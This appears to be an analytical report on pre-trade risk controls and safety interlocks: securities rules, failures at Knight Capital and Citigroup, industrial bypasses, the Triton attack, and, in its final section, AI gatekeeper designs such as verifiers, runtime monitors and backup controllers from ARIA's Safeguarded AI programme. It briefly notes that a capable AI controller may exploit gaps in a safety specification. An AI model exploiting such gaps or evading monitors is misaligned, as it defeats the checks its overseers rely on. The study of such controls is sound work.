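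Market impact is harder to check than price. A price check compares an order's price with the current quote, but a market order, which tells the exchange to trade at the best price available, has no price to compare. To protect against a bad price, the broker has to estimate how far the order would move the market, which depends on how many shares others are willing to trade. In 2022 FINRA recommended a control for market orders based on average daily volume. By 2025 it was also recommending a check on the cumulative effect of a large order split into parts, and criticising firms that ignored available liquidity and the time it takes to recover.

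The specific market-impact controls are still only recommended. A broker can satisfy the criticism with a fixed limit that takes liquidity into account, such as 2 per cent of a share's average daily volume, and its software would still compare two numbers. If the broker uses a model that forecasts the effect of each order, more of the judgement is made when the order is checked. FINRA's wording permits either approach, so the test has become more demanding but not necessarily less definite.

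Later reports also dropped some items. The 2022 report said that the rule covered digital assets that met the SEC's definition of a security, but the 2025 and 2026 reports do not mention them. They are probably still covered, because the rule applies to securities in general. The 2026 report dropped a 2025 recommendation that firms test whether their soft blocks work, but added training on when to release an order that a soft block has stopped.

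FINRA doesn't say how many firms had each deficiency, so its reports are better evidence of what examiners ask about than of how often brokers fail. The reports don't amend the SEC's rule, but they can change what brokers do even when the duty is old, because a compliance officer will read a listed deficiency as a warning.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

A June 2026 proposal would abolish Rule 611, which requires trading venues to have procedures to prevent trades at prices worse than those protected elsewhere. As a side effect, it would change the text of the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) quotes the 2010 wording of that rule's exception for routing brokers and proposes new wording.

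Under the new wording, the exception would remain only for exchange-listed options. A broker that forwards share orders on behalf of an exchange would have to run the full set of checks, not just those for mistaken orders. The SEC expects the reform as a whole to count as deregulation, but this part would extend the coverage of the checks.

The practical effect may be small. Without Rule 611, exchanges would no longer have to guard against worse prices in this way and might forward fewer orders. The original reason for the exception would still apply to those they did forward, because another broker would have checked them moments earlier. The SEC presents the amendment as a conforming change, and comments were due by 17 August 2026.

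The same proposal would remove a check without amending the paragraph that requires it. An exchange may execute an intermarket sweep order at once, without looking for better prices elsewhere, because the sender has taken responsibility for sending orders to the better-priced venues. In 2010 the SEC listed the conditions for marking an order as a sweep among the requirements that a broker must check before entry. The proposal would delete the federal definition of these orders, and rescinding Rule 611 would remove the federal conditions.

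The check would not disappear everywhere at once. Exchange and FINRA rules also use the term, and the definition of "regulatory requirements" includes those rules, so a broker would have to keep checking for each venue until that venue changed its rulebook. The SEC expects most venues, if not all, to do so. The remit can therefore shrink under the same definition that lets it grow.

Lyudvig (2026) reports in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposed changes to Regulation NMS, which includes Rule 611, could come in early 2027. Any that affect order entry would also affect what brokers' checks must enforce.

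Trading can also move to venues where the checks don't apply. On 17 September 2026 the SEC gave certain venues for tokenised shares (shares represented on a blockchain) a five-year exemption from the legal definition of an exchange. The Market Access Rule applies to orders sent to an exchange or alternative trading system. If the exempt venues are neither, a broker could send orders to them without the rule's checks. This is an inference from the definitions, and the SEC could close the gap by stating that the rule covers these venues.

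The gap would be small for now. According to Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives*, a venue may trade no more than 0.25 per cent of the previous month's average daily volume in a large company's shares, and 2.5 per cent in a smaller company's. It may not lend participants money to buy tokenised shares, and it must halt trading in a share when the main exchange does. These conditions address some of the same dangers as a broker's credit and regulatory checks, but they do not replace a check for mistaken orders.

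### Futures: a wider gate that regulators abandoned

The Market Access Rule does not cover futures contracts, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have gone further than the SEC's rule. It would have required pre-trade checks at the trading firm, the broker that clears its trades and the exchange. It would also have made some firms that trade only for themselves register with the CFTC, and required firms to keep their trading programs' source code available for inspection by the CFTC and the Justice Department without a subpoena.

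The source-code requirement drew strong opposition because firms regard their code as a trade secret. In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a narrower version that reduced the three levels of checks to two, limited registration to firms trading an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day, and required a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners before officials could see code.

The CFTC never adopted either version. In June 2020 it withdrew Regulation AT and instead proposed three general principles for futures exchanges, which it adopted that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply their own pre-trade controls, which they choose, to all electronic orders, and must tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions.

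A 2012 CFTC rule already required brokers that clear futures trades to set risk limits for their customers and screen automated orders against those limits. The withdrawal left that rule in place and stopped a proposal to extend coverage and control. It also gave futures exchanges a duty that the SEC had chosen to leave with brokers in 2010.

Regulation AT proposed a much larger remit for pre-trade checks, and the regulator later retreated from it. This does not show that the checks themselves were unpopular, because the proposal also included registration and access to source code, and trading firms complained most loudly about the source code. A proposal limited to checks might have fared differently.

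### Europe's written list

In Europe, binding rules cover several things that American brokers learn from examiners. The European Securities and Markets Authority issued guidelines on automated trading in 2012. The EU then covered the subject in MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which took effect in January 2018 along with a detailed regulation on firms that use trading algorithms.

That regulation requires price limits, a maximum value for each order, a maximum volume and a maximum number of messages. EU firms had clearer notice of the hazard posed by messages because the requirement was in the law, while US brokers learned of the same hazard from the SEC's staff and FINRA's examiners.

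The European rules also require a firm to count how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a set number, the firm's system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The American rule lets the broker choose between a lasting block and a momentary one.

European firms must also have a kill function that can cancel all their unexecuted orders in an emergency. This goes further than refusing an order, because it acts on orders that have already reached a venue. But cancelling everything may also remove orders that were protecting the firm against losses, so it is less certain to leave the firm in a safe state than rejecting an order.

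The EU and American rules each cover some trading that the other does not. The EU's regulation applies only to firms engaged in algorithmic trading, where a computer decides such matters as the timing, price or size of an order, while the American rule also covers orders typed by hand. The European rules, unlike the American one, apply to futures traded on EU venues as well as shares. MiFID II also requires the venues to be able to reject orders beyond set limits on price and volume, so the firm and the venue may each have to check the same order.

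The EU also lets firms set their own limits, such as the maximum order value, and a regulator can still argue afterwards that a limit was too high. The EU's list defines the hazards more precisely, but not what counts as an adequate limit.

Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises most firms. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority had added expectations for banks in 2018, mainly on governance, testing and risk management. British supervisors therefore started from the same written list, and they too can add to what firms do in practice by explaining how they interpret it.

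### What studies of the rule can measure

Research on the rule's effects has concentrated on market quality. *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov, 2021) uses the end of unfiltered access to study liquidity, or how easily and cheaply investors can trade. Broader checks could reduce liquidity because they take time and may discourage the fastest traders from offering to buy and sell. Changes in liquidity do not show whether the checks stop mistakes.

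Even the effect on liquidity is difficult to isolate. The rule applied to all brokers with market access, so there was no comparable group of unaffected American brokers. Researchers have to compare shares or traders that depended on unfiltered access to different degrees. The main compliance dates fell in July and November 2011, and in August the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded US government debt and share prices swung sharply. A simple comparison of trading costs before and after the rule would mix the effects of the two events.

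To find out whether the checks work, a researcher would need to know how many orders brokers blocked, how many of those were mistakes and how many mistakes got through. Public records mainly cover large mistakes that got through. Brokers hold the rest of the data in their own logs, and the rule does not require them to publish how many orders they refused.

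## How the gates have failed: wrong place, override, bypass and attack

When a gate fails badly enough, regulators and prosecutors investigate and publish what they find. These records can show which part failed and whether the response expanded the gate's scope or only made people apply the existing one, but not how often gates fail, because each investigation starts after a failure.

### Knight Capital: checks before the router and none after it

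Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its customers' orders ended up at an automated router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes checks for mistaken orders in Knight's customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders internally, all of which came before the router.

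The fault came from old code. Until 2003 the router used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares already traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, reusing the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

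When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received 212 customer orders carrying the flag and ran the old code, which no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes the router obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million.

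The 212 orders were ordinary, so they passed the earlier checks. The executions averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on single-order size would not have stopped them even if Knight had placed it after the router. The SEC's order suggests a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it.

A working limit on exposure would also have stopped the stream of orders. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, they would have passed it in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to order entry, so it could not block orders as the rule required. Knight's position monitor displayed trades after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened, but it held positions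 from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It also had nothing to hold the router in a safe state, as a tripped valve would be, while technicians searched for the fault.

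Knight's checks nominally applied to all of its orders, but they missed the orders that its own router created. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that each worked, a method that cannot reveal a missing check. Knight had reason to look again after October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

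The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The SEC did not change the rule's text, which requires controls that prevent the entry of mistaken orders but does not specify where in a broker's systems they must be. It found Knight in breach for lacking such controls "immediately prior to the submission of orders to the market". This is a natural reading, since an order has not entered the market until the router sends it, but firms had been able to overlook the point before the SEC made it explicit. The SEC also read the general duty to manage risk as covering how a broker installs software and responds to incidents. Neither reading added a new ground for refusing an order, so the response was mainly enforcement.

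This type of fault continued despite enforcement. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker whose check was meant to pause any customer order larger than 40 per cent of a stock's average daily volume. A coding error let a large mistaken order reach the market, where it briefly crashed the stock's price. According to Nasdaq, the broker's controls were deficient from September 2020 to January 2023.

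### Citigroup: one button for 646 warnings

Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London-based broker, had checks between its trader and the market, but the trader could dismiss most of them at once.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. Its price feed was down, so the system had used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure.

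At 08:56 the order entry system opened a single window with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 from hard blocks and 646 from soft blocks, which the trader could override. The window let the trader either cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and the trader overrode them without reading the list. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders, fewer than the 65 hard warnings, probably because some orders broke both the value limit and the share limit. A last window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

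The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the basket through the bank's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to CitiSmart, the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
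| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |

The two British regulators give different figures for what got through because they count at different stages. The Prudential Regulation Authority uses $196 billion, the value of the orders that left the entry system. The FCA's public announcement (2024) uses $189 billion, the value that reached the algorithm after CitiSmart had refused seven orders. CitiSmart refused them because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, not because of their size.

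Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares, partly because the algorithm was designed to spread its selling over the day. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk system and noticed an unexpected and growing position, and at 09:10:30 cancelled the basket. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

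The main failure was the gate's test, a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock. If the $58 million basket had been entered correctly, the average order would have been worth about $166,000, so the limit was some 12,000 times larger than an average order. Even in the mistaken basket, the average order was worth $1.27 billion, below the limit.

The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar limit in London would have cancelled every order. The London system did have a hard limit based on each stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders sent directly to trading venues, not to those sent through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this limit would also have stopped the entire basket had it applied.

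A soft block on the basket's total value, set at $100 million, triggered. Because the price data was missing, its warning showed only a message that the total could not be found, and the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it. Unlike a shutdown valve that closes when it loses power, Citigroup's check let the basket go ahead without the data it needed.

CitiSmart had another control that suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. During the incident this control suspended eight orders. The FCA found that the original setting would have suspended more.

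Citigroup tightened its limits within two weeks. On 5 May it cut the hard limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, and the next day it restored the 5 per cent price threshold. On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard limit on baskets and extended the volume limit to orders going through the algorithms.

The basket limit matters most for this type of mistake. At $250 million per stock, the 291 orders that got past the hard blocks could still have totalled as much as $73 billion. But the $4 billion basket limit is 69 times the basket the trader intended, so it would not stop a basket 50 times too large, worth $2.9 billion. The bank would then rely on the other limits and the soft blocks.

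The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) described the PRA case as the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. Both regulators applied existing duties and did not change their written rules. Inside the bank, however, a hard block now stopped some orders that a trader could previously have released.

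### TD Securities: overrides that nobody reviewed

A firm that allows traders to override soft blocks needs a way to tell careful overrides from careless ones. Cowen, an American broker that merged into TD Securities (USA) in December 2024, had no such system for several years.

According to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, the merged firm agreed to a censure and an $85,000 fine over its controls between November 2021 and April 2026. Until July 2025, it had no supervisory system reasonably designed to document and review traders' overrides of soft blocks.

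FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* does not name the broker, but the exchange, the fine and the rules match. It reports that the firm's check on order size acted only when an order exceeded 500 per cent of a stock's average daily volume, or five days of normal trading. The firm later cut the threshold to 30 per cent. Orders that clients had amended electronically skipped the firm's price check. The fine was part of a combined settlement of $225,000 that also covered a similar matter.

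The two accounts disagree about the firm's past. FX News Group reports that neither Cowen nor TD Securities had a relevant disciplinary history. FindKnowDo reports that the exchange treated earlier settlements as an aggravating factor. In September 2023 the predecessor firm had settled with four regulatory bodies over the same problems with the volume limit and soft blocks. It had told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so, but the exchange found that it had not fixed them. The second account is more specific and so more likely to be right, but the settlement document is needed to resolve the conflict.

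If FindKnowDo is right, enforcement in 2023 did not restore the gate, and the exchange had to enforce the same duty again. Neither settlement extended the checks to a new hazard or gave them a new power. Limits of 500 per cent and 30 per cent both fit the description "a control based on average daily volume", but the 500 per cent limit lets through nearly every mistake that the 30 per cent limit would catch.

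NYSE's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* faults Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, for not applying some checks for mistaken orders to certain limit orders and for using soft blocks on others.

### Formosa Plastics and Buncefield: bypass and neglect

An explosion at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and injured three on 23 April 2004. The plant made the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in pressurised reactors. An interlock kept the valve at the bottom of each reactor closed while the reactor was under pressure. The interlock worked, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that an operator overrode it. Vinyl chloride poured into the building and ignited (CSB, 2007).

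CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructs the likely mistake. An operator cleaning an empty reactor went down to the lower level to open its bottom valve, but probably turned the wrong way and reached a similar reactor that was in use. No display at the valve showed which reactors were running. When the valve would not open, the operator connected an air hose kept there for emergencies and forced it open.

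An operator who believed the reactor was empty would have thought the interlock was keeping the valve shut by mistake. The interlock's pressure reading was correct, but nothing at the valve showed the operator why it would not open. The hose was there because staff might need to open the valve in an emergency and move a reactor's contents elsewhere. That need justified a bypass, but not one that a single person could use without anyone else's agreement.

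The failure was therefore one of control, and it was foreseeable. The CSB found that both Formosa and Borden Chemical, which sold Formosa the plant in 2002, knew that releasing chemicals from an operating reactor could have serious consequences.

The CSB can recommend changes but cannot impose fines. It urged Formosa to set out who must approve a bypass and to analyse its most serious hazards with the layers of protection method. These recommendations concern how a company protects and assesses its interlocks, and did not change the interlock's task of keeping the valve closed under pressure.

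The problem recurred at a Kuraray America chemical plant. The CSB (2022) lists "Safety Interlock Disabling" among the safety issues in its report on an accident there.

At Buncefield, a proof test meant to reveal hidden faults accidentally created one in the gate, Tank 912's high-level switch. Staff had left off the switch's padlock, so the switch was effectively inoperable after the test.

The COMAH Competent Authority found that the tank's gauge had also stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005, when the tank returned to service, and the explosion on 11 December. Staff sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge to its top position and letting it settle again. They did not always record the fault, and the contractor who came to repair the gauge never found the cause. The switch was supposed to protect against this fault, so a less reliable gauge made the switch more important,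 but nobody appears to have drawn that conclusion and checked the switch.

The courts fined five companies, including the contractor that installed the switch and the firm that supplied it, for breaching existing duties. The official inquiry called for automatic shut-offs, which would extend the gates' powers at other depots. Tank 912 already had one, so this change alone would not have prevented its overflow. The relevant remedies there were clearer instructions, better maintenance and a switch that was harder to leave disabled.

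### Triton: an attack on the gate itself

In 2017 intruders put malicious software, now known as Triton or Trisis, on the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. An attacker, unlike a random fault, can disable a gate just before causing the emergency it guards against.

In March 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment charging an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute with taking part in the attack. The indictment alleges that the software was meant to disable the safety system while making it appear to work normally, which could have allowed an explosion or a release of toxic gas. No court has tried the charges.

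The attempt failed because of a fault in the intruders' software. According to the indictment, the fault caused the safety system to shut the plant down automatically twice. Safety controllers are designed to go to a safe state when they detect an internal fault, so the corrupted controllers stopped the process instead of letting it run without protection. Julian Gutmanis, an engineer who helped investigate, later said that the plant and its supplier had treated the first shutdown as an equipment problem. They found the malicious software only after the second.

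The usual calculations of the harm from false stops leave out that delay. After many unexplained trips, staff have less reason to suspect an intruder when another occurs, and those who want to resume production will look for a broken part.

Control was again the condition that failed. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said a physical key switch on them had been left in the position that permits changes to their programs. Like the padlock at Buncefield, the switch was a simple protection that had no effect in the wrong position.

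IEC 61511 already required plants to assess security risks to their safety systems at the time of the attack. Neither it nor the later drafts of IEC 61508 requires a pressure trip to detect whether an intruder is present. The attack led to more attention to who can reach the controllers, but each trip still guards against the same hazard.

### How effective remits shrink

No gate in these cases took on more authority than its owners had given it. In most, people let the gate cover less than its written remit, and regulators then pressed them to restore the full remit. Accident reports are biased on this point because investigators arrive when a gate has let something through. A gate that had become too strict would rarely appear in them, since the result would be lost production or unsent orders, which companies mostly keep to themselves. The cases are therefore good evidence that a gate's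 remit can shrink unnoticed, but weak evidence that it seldom grows.

False stops help explain why people override gates, because someone who has often been right to dismiss a warning has a reason to dismiss the next one. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in November 2020, in which a trader closed the same type of warning window. The trader said that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

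The strength of that reason depends on the ratio of false to genuine stops. In the earlier example of a soft block on order size, staff released about 200 legitimate orders for each mistake, so someone who released everything would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The pressure vessel, by contrast, would overpressurise about once in ten years, while its valve would close by itself about once in 29 years at the 61508 Association's failure rates. Sensor faults would add to the false stops, but an operator who assumed that every trip was false would still often be wrong. People are therefore more likely to learn to ignore soft blocks than a well-designed trip.

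Time pressure adds to this. Reading all 711 of Citigroup's warnings at one second each would have taken nearly 12 minutes, during which the bank would have carried a risk it wanted to hedge. The window's design made overriding everything the quickest way to continue. Requiring a separate reason for each override would have been unworkable with 646 soft warnings. A single limit on the basket's total value would have given the trader one message to read.

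A small rate of wrong overrides can cancel most of a gate's benefit. Suppose the vessel's trip function works as designed, with a 0.0088 probability of failure on demand, but operators wrongly override 1 in 20 genuine trips. The chance that the vessel is unprotected when it needs the function rises to about 0.058. That is nearly six times the target and within the SIL 1 band, although the function was designed for SIL 2. The function would still pass every proof test, because the tests check the equipment, not what operators do after a trip.

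Limits erode in a similar way when the people they restrict can change them. FindKnowDo's *Brokerage Firms Settle NYSE Arca Charges for Inadequate Market Access Controls* describes affiliated brokers whose traders could alter the cap on orders per second without warning or explanation. At Citigroup, equity derivatives traders changed the maximum value in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the bank's policy required. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, they did not know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so the traders were not steadily loosening the limit, but they controlled a limit that the policy had assigned to a committee.

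A limit that is too loose, or a check that is switched off, goes unnoticed until it is needed, whereas people complain about a limit that is too tight because it stops their work. In January 2021, Citigroup technicians disabled a check in the router that duplicated an earlier one, and a software bug switched off three others at the same time, including the check for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock, and it generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed first. The bank's risk staff had received no alerts because the check that should have produced them was off.

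Someone at the firm could have found these gaps by comparing what the checks did with what the policy required. Citigroup's internal auditors did part of this in August 2020, when they reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. They also named the order entry system that would accept the $444 billion basket 21 months later.

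## AI gatekeepers: what has been proposed and built

A tank switch and an order-size check compare one measurement with a set limit. A gate for a capable AI system would often have to predict an action's consequences, because the same command can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Researchers have proposed a design for a general gate of this kind, but the British programme that originally aimed to demonstrate it now has a different aim. Work on narrower gates, which check single commands against fixed rules, has progressed further.

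### A model, a specification and a proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. A verifier checks whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that outsiders can audit. The design is a gate because no output takes effect until the verifier approves it.

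The proposal is a response to the limits of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably low, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. In a model, such assumptions are at least explicit.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the British programme, suggested balancing an electricity grid as one use for an early demonstration. Supply must match demand at every moment, so grid operators keep spare capacity, called reserve, for surprises. The figures below are illustrative.

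Suppose an AI controller proposes to shut down a gas plant for the next hour to save money, which would leave 1,000 MW of reserve. In the world model, a 900 MW power station has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in any hour, and wind power has a 1 in 50 chance of falling 300 MW short of its forecast. The chance of any other event that could use up the reserve is at most 1 in 5 million. The specification allows at most a 1 in a million chance that customers lose power during the hour.

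The reserve covers either danger alone but not both together, which would remove 1,200 MW. If the two are independent, the probability that both occur together is 1/2,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 100,000. This is ten times the limit, so the verifier rejects the proposal. The controller then proposes to keep the gas plant running at a low level, which raises the reserve to 1,250 MW. That covers both dangers, leaving only the 1 in 5 million risk, so the verifier approves.

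The two dangers may not be independent, because a storm can shut down wind turbines and disconnect a power station on the same evening. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to handle Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as a probability, and to overstate the danger where necessary. If engineers do not know how the two events are related, the cautious assumption is that the wind always falls short when the power station fails. Under that assumption, the first proposal has a 1 in 2,000 chance of cutting customers off, 500 times the limit. The second still passes, because its reserve covers both events however they are related.

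Human behaviour can be treated in a similar way. Engineers can't predict exactly how many viewers of a football final will switch on a kettle at half-time, but they can put a range on the extra demand and require the plan to be safe across all of it. A wider range causes more false stops, in which the verifier refuses a plan that would have turned out fine.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. A strong guarantee starts at level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not covered. At level 9 the verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure. An untrusted AI can do the difficult work of finding a proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

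A proof of safety depends on the accuracy of the model, however. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 100,000 for each hour on the grid, this lower bound on the probability of safety is about 0.9998 for a day and about 0.92 for a year.

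In any one hour, the chance that the model is wrong is up to 50 times the chance that the approved plan fails if the model is right. A better proof would therefore hardly make the grid safer, just as a better valve does not correct a trip point set too high.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. This is sound. The second is that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, accurate models must be possible. This shows only that something can predict the world well, not that people could read and audit its predictions, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and readability may conflict.

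Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Engineers can write one by hand for a limited property, such as whether any customer loses power within the hour, but "harm" in general has disputed edge cases. Even the limited specification would allow a plan that kept everybody connected by overloading a transformer that burned out a week later. A controller that searches hard for cheap plans is likely to find such gaps, so a more capable controller needs a more accurate specification.

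### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

Refusing an action is not enough on a grid, because supply and demand must still be balanced in the next second. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that checks, while the AI is running, for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds them, it disables the AI, and a trustworthy backup takes the system to a safe state. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes the same arrangement as a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour engineers certify.

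On the grid, the main controller is the AI that schedules plants and batteries. The monitor compares measured wind and demand with the ranges in the model. The backup could be a simple program that runs more gas plants than necessary. This would cost more, but Dalrymple's 2024 thesis accepts a backup that performs worse in return for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

Suppose the wind falls 500 MW short of its forecast, which is almost impossible according to the model. Customers still have power because 750 MW of the 1,250 MW reserve remains. But the proof depended on the model, so the monitor should hand over to the backup. If the reserve is shrinking by 50 MW a minute and the backup needs ten minutes to start another plant, the handover must happen while at least 500 MW remains, which gives the monitor five minutes. Designers would have to specify this deadline, as they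 specify the response time of a pressure trip.

The parts correspond to those of a safety instrumented system as follows.

| Safety instrumented system | AI design | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | Main controller | AI that schedules plants and batteries |
| Hazard analysis | World model | Chances of plant failures and wind shortfalls |
| Safety requirements specification | Safety specification | At most a 1 in a million chance of cutting customers off in an hour |
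| Sensors and logic solver | Runtime monitor | Comparison of measured wind with the modelled range |
| Final element, such as a valve | Switch to the backup controller | Handover of control |
| Safe state | Condition that the backup can maintain | All customers supplied, at higher cost |

If the verifier checks the main controller before installation, it does the work of the reliability calculation and the independent assessment. If it checks each action during operation, it replaces the logic solver, but tests a forecast instead of a sensor reading.

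A valve has only one response, but the backup has to keep deciding how much power each power plant should produce. That makes it a controller, so its powers must be assessed as carefully as the monitor's. As in an industrial plant, the monitor also needs its own sensors.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest giving approvals an expiry date. An AI might have permission to run the grid for a day, after which it would shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. Citigroup's price threshold stayed at 15 per cent for more than two years because nobody had to renew it, whereas an approval with an expiry date would lapse if neglected.

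### How Safeguarded AI changed its aim

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, is backing the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. In the first version of the programme's thesis, published in February 2024, Dalrymple described a "gatekeeper" as an AI whose job is to understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed specifications. The programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

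Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would lead to a global scientific consensus that developers could confine the most powerful AI to systems with quantitative safety guarantees and still profit from it. He treated the choice between this safe route and racing ahead as a game between rival developers or states. If the safe route takes decades and earns little, each player does better by racing ahead, whatever the others do. If it is short and profitable enough, each prefers to take it as long as the others do too.

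He estimated that people in 2024 thought the safe route would take about 30 years of research and earn 3 per cent of the profits of unconstrained AI. He hoped a successful programme would move those perceptions to 13 years and 6 per cent. The demonstration was important because his argument depended on what people believed as well as on what the technology could do.

One strand of the programme was to train AI systems to build world models, find proofs and produce controllers that are easy to verify. ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare proposals, and planned a single award of £18 million for the work. It stopped the selection before making that award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said the latest general-purpose models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought such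 models would acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in version 2.0 of the thesis. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Under the new plan, the programme cancels its machine-learning strand and starts with cybersecurity. The strand's £18 million goes to open-source tools with which many AI agents can write programs and prove them correct. Ammann points to an earlier American defence project, HACMS, whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

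ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* home page gives another reason for dropping a planned call for projects on physical systems. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA considers that hypothesis disproved. Once the public can use a dangerous model directly, a gatekeeper covers only the people who choose to go through it.

The two versions answer the questions on remit differently.

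| Question | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | Approve or refuse an AI controller, and switch to a backup when verification fails | Check proofs about software and designs, with monitors and backups for some physical systems |
| Hazards | The harms listed in each application's specification | Breaches of stated properties, starting with security flaws |
| Coverage | Eventually, all use of the most powerful AI | Whatever the tools' users choose to verify |
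| Test | A limit on the probability of harm, according to a world model | A proof that a product meets its specification, with probability limits where needed |
| Control | Affected groups agree on acceptable risks and decide on each deployment | The organisations that use the tools, while researchers study how to involve the public |

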